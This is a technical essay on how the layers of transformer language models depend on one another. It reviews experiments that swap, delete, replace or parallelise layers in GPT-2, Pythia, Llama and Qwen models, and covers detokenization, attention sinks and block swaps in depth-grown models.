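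A correction has to come after what it corrects, so we would expect adjacent swaps to do more damage in models with this pattern. GPT-2 doesn't have the pattern, and it was less damaged by swaps than Pythia, the other main family in the swap experiments. However, Pythia wasn't one of the seven families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, so we don't know whether the pattern explains the difference. Measuring swap damage in Llama 3 and GPT-2 models of similar depth would be a first test, although the two families differ in many other ways.

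Defenders of iterative inference can reply that refinement and specialization are compatible. An editor who checks only dates and another who checks only spelling both improve the same draft, and it rarely matters who goes first. Likewise, layers with different specialties could each lower the loss, and a model would tolerate swaps because the layers' corrections are mostly independent. Lad and colleagues combine the two ideas, applying each to a different half of the model's layers.

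This reply is plausible, but it makes the view harder to distinguish from its rivals. If layers with similar specialties sit next to each other, they form something very like a stage. Greff and colleagues already describe networks that refine within stages and change their representation between them. The remaining difference would be gradual refinement's claim that later layers improve an existing answer and don't need a finished result from earlier ones.

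That claim bears on the title question of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás et al., 2025). Depth is most useful if later layers can build on earlier results. For example, a model that completes "The capital of the country where Ibsen was born is" in steps has to identify Norway before it can look up Oslo. Moving the layers that look up the capital ahead of those that identify the country should ruin this answer but do much less harm to the answer for "The capital of Norway is". If the layers only gradually refine a guess, the swap should harm both answers about equally, provided the prompts are equally difficult in other respects.

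## What a harmless swap shows

Most swaps of two layers in the middle of a model barely change its predictions, but it is hard to tell why. The layers may do the same work. They may also do different work without using each other's output, or use that output in ways that cancel out.

### The difference between the two orders

Let f and g be the corrections that two neighbouring layers compute, and let x be the residual stream that reaches them, at all token positions at once. The two orders produce:

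f first: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

g first: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the difference between the two orders:

[g(x + f(x)) − g(x)] − [f(x + g(x)) − f(x)]

The left-hand bracket is f's effect on g, meaning how much g's correction changes because f ran before it. The right-hand bracket is g's effect on f. When the corrections are small, f's effect on g is approximately J_g f. Here J_g is the Jacobian of g, a matrix of the rates at which each coordinate of g's output changes with each coordinate of its input. To first order, the difference is therefore:

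J_g f − J_f g

In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) prove the same expansion for the attention and the MLP inside a single layer. The algebra is the same for any two smooth functions that make small corrections.

For example, suppose a stream has three coordinates, x = (1, 0, 0). Layer f adds 0.1 of coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, and layer g adds 0.1 of coordinate 2 to coordinate 3. If f runs first, the output is (1, 0.1, 0.01). If g runs first, coordinate 2 is still 0 when g reads it, and the output is (1, 0.1, 0). Deleting f gives (1, 0, 0).

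The swap loses only the 0.01, the composed term that g produces from f's output. Deleting f loses that term and f's own 0.1, so it does about ten times as much damage. Lad and colleagues found the same ordering in the middle of real models, where swaps did less harm than the matched deletions. In this example, the swap is nearly harmless even though g does nothing without f. The two layers relate as successive stages should, with the first preparing material that the second uses.

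If g's factor is raised from 0.1 to 10, the normal order gives (1, 0.1, 1), the swap gives (1, 0.1, 0), and deleting f gives (1, 0, 0). The swap now changes the output almost as much as the deletion does. The division of labour between f and g is the same as before, and only the strength of g's response to what f wrote has changed.

A factor of 10 is realistic for some layers. Garcia estimated the most that each layer can amplify a small change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium, these estimates average between 0.75 and 1.8 for every layer except the first and last. In the last three layers of Pythia 410M, they average about 10 to 12, which fits the damage from swapping Pythia's last two layers. But these are upper limits, because a neighbour's correction may not point in the direction that a layer amplifies most.

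### Layers that depend on each other and still commute

The difference between the orders can also vanish because the two effects are equal. In a version of the self-repair example where the correct output is 16, f closes half of the remaining gap and g closes a quarter. Starting from 0, f adds 8 and g then adds 2, for a total of 10. In the other order, g adds 4 and f then adds 6, which is also 10.

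The two layers commute exactly, but each still affects what the other adds. Either layer adds 2 less when it runs second, because the first has already closed part of the gap. Replacing one layer with a copy of the other would also change the result, since running f twice gives 12 and running g twice gives 7.

Running both layers on the same input shows that g depends on f's output. The result is then x + f(x) + g(x), or 12 in this example. It differs from the normal output only by f's effect on g, which nothing cancels. Mudarisov and colleagues make the general point that the error from running two functions in parallel can't be worked out from the error of reversing their order.

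The table shows how far each intervention moves the output from its normal value. In the first row, the two layers add fixed amounts, (3, 0) and (0, 1), so each layer changes a different coordinate.

| Relationship between the layers | Swap | Parallel | Replacement (worse direction) | Deleting f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, separate jobs | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Shared target | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
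| Chain, g's factor 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chain, g's factor 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Sun and colleagues ran Llama 2's middle layers in parallel but averaged their corrections, which also made each one smaller. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, added the corrections at full size, which is the cleaner test. They also used Llama 2 7B, whose normal perplexity on their text was 6.2. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel raised it to 9.3, about as much as shuffling layers 15 to 25, which raised it to 9.1. Running only neighbouring pairs in parallel let them cover a much longer stretch with similar damage. With 13 such pairs between layers 4 and 29, perplexity was again 9.1, an increase of about 0.38 nats per token, or 0.03 per pair if every pair contributed equally.

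Calvo González and colleagues take the shuffling result to mean that several layers work at the same level of abstraction. The parallel results support the narrower claim that neighbouring layers in this model need little of each other's output. Two layers with unrelated functions would pass that test just as easily. Running layers in threes worked less well than running them in pairs, so the effect of losing that output does accumulate.

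Neighbouring layers still affect each other. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim measured f's effect on g directly and divided the length of that effect by the length of g's actual correction. Averaged over adjacent pairs, the ratio was between 0.52 and 0.80 in seven trained models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, up from between 0.30 and 0.43 at the earliest checkpoints.

Subtracting this effect from the residual stream raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length did, in all seven models. For two layers, this subtraction is the same as running them in parallel. The result was the same for the computation that three to six consecutive layers produce only together.

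The two sets of results are compatible if layers make small corrections to the stream. Suppose g's correction is 10% as long as the stream, and f's effect on g is 60% as long as that correction. Losing f's effect then changes g's correction a lot, but shifts the stream that the next layer receives by only 6% of its length.

The averages probably hide large differences between layers. Mudarisov and colleagues measured a similar effect inside single layers by testing how much the MLP's output changes if it runs before attention has added anything. In GPT-2 Large, running attention and MLP in parallel in the 18 least sensitive layers raised the loss by only 0.02, while doing the same in four of the most sensitive layers raised it by 0.29.

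### How a swap can miss a boundary between stages

Stages usually contain many layers, which makes the boundary between them harder to detect. In a 20-layer version of the chain example, each of the first ten layers adds 0.1 of coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, and each of the last ten adds 0.1 of coordinate 2 to coordinate 3. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the output is (1, 1, 1).

This model has two strict stages, because the last ten layers use what the first ten write and can do nothing without it. Swapping two layers within a stage has no effect. Swapping the two layers at the boundary lowers coordinate 3 from 1 to 0.99, because one second-stage layer now runs when coordinate 2 is at 0.9. This swap reverses the order of only one of the 100 pairs of a first-stage layer and a second-stage layer.

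The damage peaks at the boundary, as the stage hypothesis predicts, but the peak is 1% high. Nobody would notice it in a real model, where layers differ for many other reasons. So the lack of a reported peak near the midpoint in the swap experiments is only weak evidence against a boundary there.

Reversing all 20 layers, by contrast, leaves coordinate 3 at zero. So Llama 2's gradual decline under wide reversals is stronger evidence against a strict handover than any harmless adjacent swap is. For the same reason, moving whole blocks of layers would also be a strong test.

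### Replacement and swap distances

In *No Free Swap*, a preprint from May 2026, Garcia compared replacing a layer with swapping two layers, and ran at least one of these interventions on each of 13 models. He measures the distance between two layers as the mean KL divergence that the intervention causes. He numbers layers from zero, so his layer 3 is the fourth in the stack.

The most complete data on replacement are for GPT-2 Medium and cover all 276 pairs of its 24 layers, tested on 100 prompts. The distance was below 0.05 nats for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98. Layers 3 to 12 form a cluster in which most pairs are below 0.10, and layers 0 to 2 and 13 to 23 form separate blocks.

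The edge between layers 12 and 13 is close to half depth, where Lad and colleagues put the change from feature engineering to prediction ensembling. But 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs, including layers 12 and 13, are below 0.10. The blocks appear only when a layer replaces one further away.

GPT-2 XL has a sharper interruption. Replacement distance is below 0.10 for 42 of its 47 adjacent pairs but reaches 0.83 at layer 13, which splits the close pairs into two clusters. Layer 13 is less than a third of the way through the model, well before the midpoint, where cosine similarities changed. The spike could mark a boundary or a single unusual layer between two similar groups. Copying layer 12 over layer 14, and the reverse, would help distinguish these possibilities, but Garcia tested only adjacent pairs in this model.

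In GPT-2 models, swap and replacement distances are about equal. They come apart in Qwen3-8B.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 102, up to three places apart | 31, all adjacent |
| Text | 500 prompts of 128 tokens | 100 prompts of 64 tokens |
| Pairs below 0.10 by swap | 18 | 31 |
| Pairs below 0.10 by replacement | 0 | 27 |
| Closest pair by swap | 25 and 26 (0.056) | 25 and 26 (0.001) |
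| Closest pair by replacement | 15 and 17 (0.171) | 11 and 12 (0.005) |

Swapping layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B gives a distance of 0.056, but replacing one with the other gives 0.334. Neither layer can replace the other even though changing their order does little damage, so a swap that does little damage is poor evidence that two layers do the same work. In Qwen, swaps do less than half as much damage as replacements when the layers are adjacent, but almost as much when they are three places apart.

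In Llama-3.1-8B, both distances are small for most pairs. The 31 swaps below 0.10 must include the swap of the first two layers and the swap of the last two. Swaps at the ends damage GPT-2 and Pythia, so Llama-3.1-8B would be an exception, and the result needs an independent check.

### How the gap grows during training

Garcia also followed two 24-layer Pythia models through training. He subtracted each adjacent pair's swap distance from its replacement distance and averaged the results. In Pythia 410M, the average difference grew from 0.035 nats before training to 0.263 at the end. In Pythia 1.4B, it grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily.

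Some of this growth is almost automatic. An untrained model spreads its probability nearly evenly over the vocabulary, whatever its layers do, so neither intervention can change the output much and the gap has to start near zero. The measurements in *Functional Depth Is Learned* avoid this problem by measuring each effect relative to the layer's own correction, and they also show neighbouring layers becoming more dependent on each other. In Pythia 410M, this ratio rose from 0.35 to 0.62 over the first 64,000 training steps.

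The larger model has the larger mean gap but the lower median, at 0.067 compared with 0.148. Most of its pairs have a small gap, and a few have a very large one, up to 2.4 nats. The layers in those few pairs are the best candidates for doing something their neighbours can't.

Garcia concludes that the gap in damage between adjacent swaps and replacements depends mainly on training time and on the distance between the layers. He first suspected rotary position encoding, a way of marking token positions that Pythia, Qwen and Llama use and GPT-2 does not, but his controls count against it. Adjacent swaps did less damage than replacements both in small models he trained with rotary encoding and in those he trained without it. The gap also remained when he switched the encoding off in Qwen3-8B.

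### Choosing layers to delete

To see whether the choice of test matters in practice, Garcia used each distance to pick layers to delete and measured how much perplexity rose. The table also includes a random choice of layers and SLEB, an earlier method that deletes one layer at a time and rescores the rest after each deletion.

| Model and layers deleted | Picked by swap | Picked by replacement | Random | SLEB |
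|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 1 | +2.5% | +11.2% | +6.6% | +2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 3 | +10.2% | +48.1% | +17.2% | +11.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 5 | +45.4% | +116.5% | not reported | +46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 | +9.2% | +9.2% | +20.2% | +9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 | +40.3% | +39.1% | +40.4% | +28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | +85.0% | +84.7% | +142.1% | +57.2% |

On Qwen3-8B, swap distance picks much safer layers than replacement distance, which does worse than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B the two are equally good, and for three layers neither beats a random choice.

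The Qwen result is hard to interpret. For three and five deletions, the swap figures come from a version that takes layers only from a region between layers 15 and 21. When the deletions are spread out, the degradation for three layers is 15.3%, close to the 17.2% for random deletion. It is also unclear why layer 17 was deleted first. Garcia's stated rule starts with a layer from the closest pair, which would be 25 or 26 by swap distance, whereas layer 17 belongs to the closest pair by replacement. The same rule does reproduce his first choices for Llama.

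His argument for using swap distance also has a gap. He reasons that if two layers commute, f's effect on g must be small, so the layers contribute independently and the model can do without the weaker one. This doesn't follow, because large effects can cancel, as the shared-target example shows and an appendix to his own paper describes. He found 14 pairs in Pythia 1.4B with a swap distance below 0.05. For an earlier checkpoint of that model, Kim and Lim put f's effect on g at 0.58 of g's correction on average.

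Across all the pairs he compared, replacement distance predicted the damage from deletion better than swap distance did. The rank correlations were 0.64 versus 0.48 in Pythia 1.4B, and 0.78 versus 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. This doesn't contradict the table, because a score can be right about most layers and still put the wrong few at the top. But it makes it hard to say that either distance measures how dispensable a layer is.

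### Errors and limits in the data

*No Free Swap* is the work of one independent researcher, and several of its statements conflict with its own numbers.

The most serious case is GPT-2 Medium, for which Garcia reports a rank correlation of −0.229 between replacement distance and the harm done by deletion over all 276 pairs. Garcia concludes that deletion does less harm in closer pairs, but a negative correlation means that it tended to do more. The correlation is weak, and its very low p-value was calculated as if the pairs were independent, although each layer appears in 23 of them.

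For Llama-3.1-8B, a table gives 31 pairs with a swap distance below 0.05, while the note under it gives 26. The count of 26 can't be right if the other reported results are. The reported replacement distance is below 0.05 for 27 pairs, and every pair's swap distance is reported to be smaller than its replacement distance, so at least 27 pairs must have a swap distance below 0.05.

He also writes that every pair involving the first or last layer of GPT-2 Medium has a distance above 2.0, but only one adjacent pair is above 0.10. He states that swaps never do more damage than replacements in any model he tested, but in most of the small models he trained himself, swaps did more damage on average.

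The evaluations are small. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the effect of deleting layers was measured on about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. But on Qwen3-8B, the 95% confidence intervals for the swap and replacement choices don't overlap when three or five layers are deleted, so the small sample is unlikely to explain that difference. The central finding, a sixfold difference between swapping and replacing the same two layers, doesn't depend on any of the disputed counts, but someone else still needs to reproduce it.

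### Matching the test to the claim

Replacing one layer with another can test whether the two do the same work only if the result is compared with deleting the layer. Layers 4 and 5 have the lowest replacement distance of any pair in GPT-2 Medium. Garcia found that copying layer 5 over layer 4 raised perplexity by 5.5%, about the same as deleting layer 4 (5.6%). Copying layer 4 over layer 5 raised it by 6.6%, more than deleting layer 5 (5.1%). The low replacement distance therefore shows that the model can do without either layer, not that one does the other's work.

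Llama-3.1-8B may be different, in that a copy of layer 12 may make up for most of the loss of layer 11. Replacing either layer with a copy of the other gives a distance of 0.005 nats, while deleting layer 11 raises perplexity by 9.2%, or about 0.09 nats per token. The comparison is rough because the two results use different measures and different texts.

*SHARP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) copied only the MLP of one layer into the next in Llama 2 7B. Except at the first and last layers, most copies raised perplexity only slightly. This result also needs to be compared with removing the MLP, because a model that can do without an MLP might also tolerate the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that the layers' weights differ greatly, so tolerating a copy doesn't imply that the weights are similar. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing both layers 4 and 5 with the average of their weights caused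 a KL divergence of 1.85 nats, about 50 times that of using either layer in both positions.

If swapping two layers does no harm, they may be independent or identical. If the swap does harm, they can't be identical, and at least one must respond to the other. Because a harmless swap can't establish independence, researchers can test for it by running the two layers in parallel at full size, which removes only the first layer's effect on the second.

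The effect of deleting a layer depends on which other layers remain. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 2 and 3 were the two least harmful to delete by one single-layer measure. Deleting layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3%, but deleting both raised it by 63%.

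## What the damage at the first and last layers shows

The most damaging interventions involve the first layer and, in Pythia, the last two. These layers may perform computations that no other layer can. But they may also change the residual stream so much that, without them, the next layer or the output matrix receives vectors unlike any it received in training. The damage would then be weak evidence about what these layers do.

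### The first layer as an extension of the embedding

Lad and colleagues combine the two explanations. They infer from the damage that the first layer extends the embedding by converting vectors from the lookup table's format into the one the other layers use. Without that conversion, they argue, the rest of the network receives input it can't handle.

The June 2025 text adds that the first layer depends only on the current token. This is wrong for the layer as a whole, because its attention can use every earlier token. The 2024 version limits the claim to the first MLP in models that run attention and MLP in parallel. That narrower claim is correct for Pythia but would be wrong for GPT-2.

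This kind of conversion would explain why image networks have the same weakness. Belrose and colleagues point out that the first layer is also exceptionally important in ResNets, and vision transformers depend on theirs too. These networks must convert raw input but have no word fragments to join, so a fragile first layer is not in itself a sign of detokenization.

### Where models join word fragments

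Patching gives more direct evidence about detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan et al., 2025) found that a word's representation becomes readable at its last fragment in the early to middle layers. It proposed that attention gathers the fragments and MLPs then retrieve the word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the process to particular components.

Researchers took words that a tokenizer stores as one token, such as "poor", and fed them to the model in two pieces, "po" and "or". They then measured canonicity, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and at the whole word, near the end of the model. In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" scores 0.91, but "err" + "or" scores only 0.48, so the model largely fails to recognize "error". Canonicity also predicts whether the model will respond to a split word as it does to the whole word. The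 fifth of splits with the highest canonicity led to the same top prediction as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

"Poor" and "error" share their last fragment, so the difference between them must come from what attention brings over from the first fragment. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at "or" (layer 1 in their numbering, which starts at zero) from the successful run into the failed one. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a full reconstruction of the other word. A similar patch between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6%, so the second layer's attention matters much more when there is a word to assemble.

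Pairs of words that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", isolate the MLP's effect. For these pairs, patching the second layer's attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching its MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment.

In the pairs that share a last fragment, patching anything before the second layer had no effect. The first layer of Llama 2 7B seems to pass no usable information between fragments, so the 2025 text's claim about the current token may be roughly true in practice, at least for word building. Joining the fragments still depends on how the first layer prepares them. Removing the output of either of the first two MLPs at the last fragment did similar damage, and removing the second MLP's output lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

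All twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families, use the same two steps, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, the scheme in Pythia and Llama, need 1 to 5 layers to close 80% of the gap. Models with learned position vectors, the scheme in GPT-2, need 5 to 10. Longer words also take more layers. In Llama 2 7B, words split into two fragments reach the 80% mark at the third layer, and words split into six reach it at the seventh.

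Deleting a layer does damage almost only when it is the first layer, and neither depth profile shows that pattern. If five or more layers share the work of joining tokens into words, deleting one of them may do little damage. If the second layer does most of the joining, deleting it should worsen predictions mainly at the ends of split words, and an average over a million tokens could hide the effect. Comparing KL divergence at those positions and at whole words would show whether the average hides it.

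The patching method only works on words that also exist as single tokens, so it leaves out the rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits. Detokenization probably matters most for these.

### Unfamiliar input after a deletion

*Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increases the length of the residual stream. Every layer increased it, and the largest jump, more than 70%, came in the early layers. If a layer increases the stream's length from 1 to 1.7 by adding a vector orthogonal to it, that vector has a length of about 1.4, which is longer than the stream it was added to. Without that vector, the next layer's input would point about 54 degrees away from its usual direction.

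In the 2024 version of the swap study, Lad and colleagues similarly speculate that order matters in the first and last layers because those layers change the stream so much.

Deleting a layer changes the stream's length as well as its direction. Normalization keeps the length from affecting the next layer's computation, but that layer adds its correction to the unnormalized stream, so the correction has more weight when the stream is shorter. Chen and colleagues compensate by multiplying the stream by a constant after each deletion, which restores its usual length but none of the missing content.

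Deleting five layers of Llama 3 8B with this method gave an average perplexity of 14.6 over three texts, compared with 28.7 without the method and 8.5 for the intact model. But after each repair the method also updates the choice of which layer to delete next, so some of the gain comes from choosing better layers.

In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared rescaling with a more flexible repair. They fitted a matrix that maps the stream before the gap as closely as possible to the stream the next layer normally receives. The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in percent.

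| Model | Layers deleted | No repair | Rescaling | Fitted matrix | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 42.6 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 44.7 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7 of 32 | 48.0 | 45.8 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11 of 32 | 46.5 | 42.8 | 52.1 | 63.9 |

Rescaling helped in only one of the four cases, so the wrong length seems to explain little of this damage. The fitted matrix recovered between 32% and 69% of the lost accuracy. But it has almost 17 million entries and can imitate part of the deleted layers' work, so this recovery doesn't show that unfamiliar input was the problem.

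Both papers aim to make models smaller, so they delete layers the model can work without. Two of the selection rules Chen and colleagues use exempt the first four and last two layers from deletion. Someone would have to repeat the comparison on the first layer to learn whether removing it does harm for the same reasons.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

An early layer may also matter because of its effect on a single token. In many transformers, attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, regardless of the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to 1, so when the head has nothing useful to add, the weight has to go somewhere harmless. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to a sink whose vector contributes nothing. If the sink disappears and the head spreads all its weight over the other tokens in the same proportions,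 it adds ten times as much to the stream as before.

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, a few coordinates of the first token's stream that grow to at least a thousand times the typical size. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes them as nearly constant across inputs, like a fixed bias, and cites earlier work in which zeroing the largest few made a model collapse. Deleting the layer that creates them could therefore break a model without removing any information about the text.

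In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the output of the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B, at the first token only, and the massive activations no longer formed. Before the removal, 85 to 100% of the heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, and afterward none did.

Other models create massive activations later. In Pythia 410M, they appear at the sixth layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in ordinary GPT-2 models the first token's vector grows most at layer 3, from a length of about 500 to 3,600. If missing massive activations caused the collapse, deleting these layers should be catastrophic too, but in both families the first layer is the only early layer whose deletion is catastrophic.

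This doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Pythia 410M builds its massive activations in more than one step, so deleting a single layer may remove only some of them. Second, GPT-2's attention sink depends partly on how the first layer's MLP transforms the position encoding, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), so deleting the first layer could disable the sink before layer 3 runs.

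In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that sinks and massive activations stop occurring together in models that do not normalize the input to each layer in the usual way. Losing the sink may be less serious than losing the first layer. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing the sink completely hurt performance, but weakening it moderately improved it.

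GPT-2 versions without normalization layers offer a cleaner test. In these models, the length of the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 at every depth. If deleting the first layer ruins them as well, missing massive activations can't be the main cause of the damage.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the change in Pythia 410M occurs at the sixth layer for every input. They use such changes to mark the start of a middle phase. Attention mixes tokens broadly before this phase and much less once it begins. This boundary is sharper than any that Lad and colleagues propose, yet they report no peak in damage there. Deleting one layer at a time can apparently miss an abrupt change between the first and last layers, perhaps because several layers contribute to it.

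### Replacing a layer's output with zero or its average

If later layers rely on constants, mean ablation should be a fairer test than deletion, but the ordinary version, which averages over all positions, fails for massive activations. Suppose one coordinate of a layer's output is 1,000 at the first token and 0 at the next 999. Mean ablation would replace every value with the average, 1, so the first token would still lack its massive activation. Averaging separately for each position would restore it.

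Swapping layers avoids the choice between replacing a layer's output with zero and replacing it with an average, but a layer may still lack a constant it needs. When the first two layers swap places, the original second layer runs first and may fail because the original first layer hasn't yet added that constant to the residual stream.

### The last layers

The proposed fourth stage adjusts the final probabilities, partly by suppressing unlikely tokens. In some Pythia models, however, the entropy of the provisional prediction rises in the last layers. Lad and colleagues suggest in the 2024 version that suppression neurons there reduce overconfidence. Swapping the last two layers must have disrupted more than this calibration, because Pythia's predictions become very spread out, whereas losing the calibration alone would make them too confident.

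In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues studied a more specific mechanism, confidence-regulating neurons. Joshi and colleagues note that recent work links calibration to "entropy neurons" in the final layer and to the null space of the output matrix, the directions that the matrix ignores. A neuron that writes in such a direction has no direct effect on any token's score, but it lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks the stream's other components.

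For example, suppose the part of the stream that the output matrix reads has length 3, and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in the null space. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so normalization shrinks the readable part, and therefore every score, to 60% of its previous size. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for "Oslo", "Bergen" and "the" become about 0.56, 0.26 and 0.17. Entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.98 nats, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

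Such neurons are good candidates for a special function at the end of the model, and the count of suppression neurons probably misses them because they don't single out particular tokens. But the damage from swaps is poor evidence for them. If their layer runs one place early, their vectors stay in the residual stream and still reach the final normalization, unless the other layer removes them. Losing these neurons should also rarely change the top token.

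A more general explanation is that MLP outputs are largest in norm in the last layers, and size alone can make order matter. Applying two corrections f and g in different orders gives results that differ by approximately J_g f − J_f g, where J_f and J_g are their Jacobians. Making both corrections five times as large, with everything else equal, therefore makes the difference about 25 times as large.

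The last layers also have no later layers to correct their errors. Patrawala and colleagues describe models in which each layer partly corrects the one before. In such models, swapping the last two layers would leave the second-to-last layer's output uncorrected.

But both explanations also apply to GPT-2. Its MLP outputs also peak near the end, and nothing follows its last layer either, yet its predictions stay largely the same when its last two layers are swapped. Pythia's late layers may respond more strongly to changes in their input, as Garcia's estimates for the 410M model suggest.

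The output matrix may matter too. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and score tokens, while Pythia uses two. Lad and colleagues mention the shared matrix as a possible reason for an unexplained rise in attention's contribution in GPT-2's final layers. A shared matrix might also leave GPT-2's last layer with less conversion to do, which would make that layer's position less important. An experiment could test this by training the same architecture with one matrix and with two, then swapping the last layers within each model.

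### Controls that would separate the explanations

For the first layer, researchers could restore part of what a deletion removes and see whether the model recovers.

| Control after deleting the first layer | What it restores | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the layer's output at the first token only | Massive activations and the attention sink | The missing sink did the damage |
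| Shift and scale each coordinate of the stream to its usual mean and spread | Familiar input statistics | The second layer couldn't handle its input |
| Add the layer's average output for the current token | Everything that depends on the token alone | The first layer extends the embedding |

The second control uses only two numbers per coordinate, or 8,192 in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream, so it is far less able than a full matrix to reproduce what the missing layer does. The third also brings the input closer to what the next layer normally receives, so only its advantage over the second would count as evidence for an extended embedding. If none of the three worked, the most likely remaining explanation would be the layer's use of context.

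Deleting the last layer gives exactly the same prediction as applying the logit lens after the second-to-last layer, so the existing tuned lens can serve as a control. If its correction at that point removes most of the damage, the last layer mostly performs a conversion that a linear map can do, rather than a complex selection among tokens.

Testing the effect of a correction's size requires changing the size without removing the layer. *TAPIOCA* (2026) does this for layers whose removal improves a model's accuracy on a task. It scales one layer's correction and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy rises almost steadily as the correction shrinks.

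The same method could enlarge the corrections of two middle layers until they are as long, relative to the stream, as those of Pythia's last two. Researchers would then run the model with the enlarged layers in their normal order and swapped. If the model collapsed only when they were swapped, large corrections would be enough to make order critical, even in middle layers. If the swap did little harm, the damage from swapping Pythia's last layers would need another explanation, such as their particular function or the lack of later layers to repair it.

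## Whether the pattern holds for larger moves and other models

If a model works in stages, its layers should be able to move within a stage but not across a boundary. Adjacent swaps barely test this, because each layer moves only one place. Larger moves test it more strongly. In the 20-layer toy model, ten layers prepare material that the next ten use, and the output falls from 1 by 0.01 for every pair of layers from different stages that runs in the wrong order. Swapping two neighbouring blocks of k layers at the boundary reverses k² such pairs, so the output falls to 0.96 for blocks of two, 0.84 for four and 0.36 for eight.

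### Block swaps in conventional and grown models

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) swapped blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers in language models they had trained. The smaller models have 360 million parameters and 32 layers, and the larger ones have 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. Each size comes in a conventional version, which has all its layers from the start, and in versions that gain layers during training.

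A grown model starts with four layers. After some training, the researchers copy four of its layers, insert the copies in the middle and continue training. They repeat this until the model reaches full depth. The copies start with the same weights as the original layers and then diverge from them. The two growing methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, sometimes copy different layers. In an eight-layer model, MIDAS copies the first four, which gives 1-2-3-4-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8. LIDAS copies the four around the midpoint, which gives 1-2-3-4-5-6-3-4-5-6-7-8. The larger model reaches 24 layers after about 121,000 of its 200,000 training steps.

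The swap tests used LAMBADA and variable assignment, a task that lists values such as "o=23" and "k=3" and then asks for one of them. Guessing scores 20% on variable assignment. The table shows the accuracies of the unaltered 1.7-billion-parameter models and the result of swapping two eight-layer blocks in the middle.

| Model | LAMBADA | Variable assignment | After the eight-layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
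| Conventional | 50.1% | 48.8% | Falls to chance |
| MIDAS | 50.8% | 62.0% | Stays above chance |
| LIDAS | 51.4% | 68.8% | Stays above chance |

Swapping single layers did little harm to any of the models except near the input, as Lad and colleagues had found. As the swapped blocks got larger, the conventional model's accuracy fell quickly, while the grown models lost relatively little with blocks of up to four layers. Accuracy generally fell more on variable assignment than on LAMBADA. Kapl and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their size.

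The four-stage view predicts the conventional model's collapse, because swapping layers 5–12 with layers 13–20 makes the proposed prediction layers run before most of the feature layers. But as with the wide reversals of Llama 2's middle, no swap of this size avoids the midpoint for comparison, since two blocks of eight cover 16 of the 24 layers. Blocks of four are more useful because 10 of their 17 possible positions lie entirely in one half. If there were a sharp boundary at the midpoint, swapping layers 9–12 with layers 13–16 should do the most damage of any four-layer swap outside the ends, but Kapl and colleagues describe no such peak.

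### Order as a product of training

The conventional and grown models have the same architecture and training data, and their losses on unseen text are almost identical, at 1.96 to 1.97 for the larger size. Yet only the conventional model depends heavily on the order of large blocks. Predicting text well therefore doesn't require that dependence, and how a model is trained can determine whether it develops.

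The grown models may tolerate block swaps because their blocks still do similar work, rather than because the blocks work independently. Every layer in these models descends from one of the first four. Immediately after a growth step, swapping a MIDAS block with its fresh copy changes nothing, because the weights are identical. By the end of training the blocks have diverged, but their MLP weights still resemble each other, whereas in the conventional model the similarity between blocks is close to zero. Replacing one block with a copy of another would test this explanation. If the blocks do similar work, the replacement should do little more damage than the swap.

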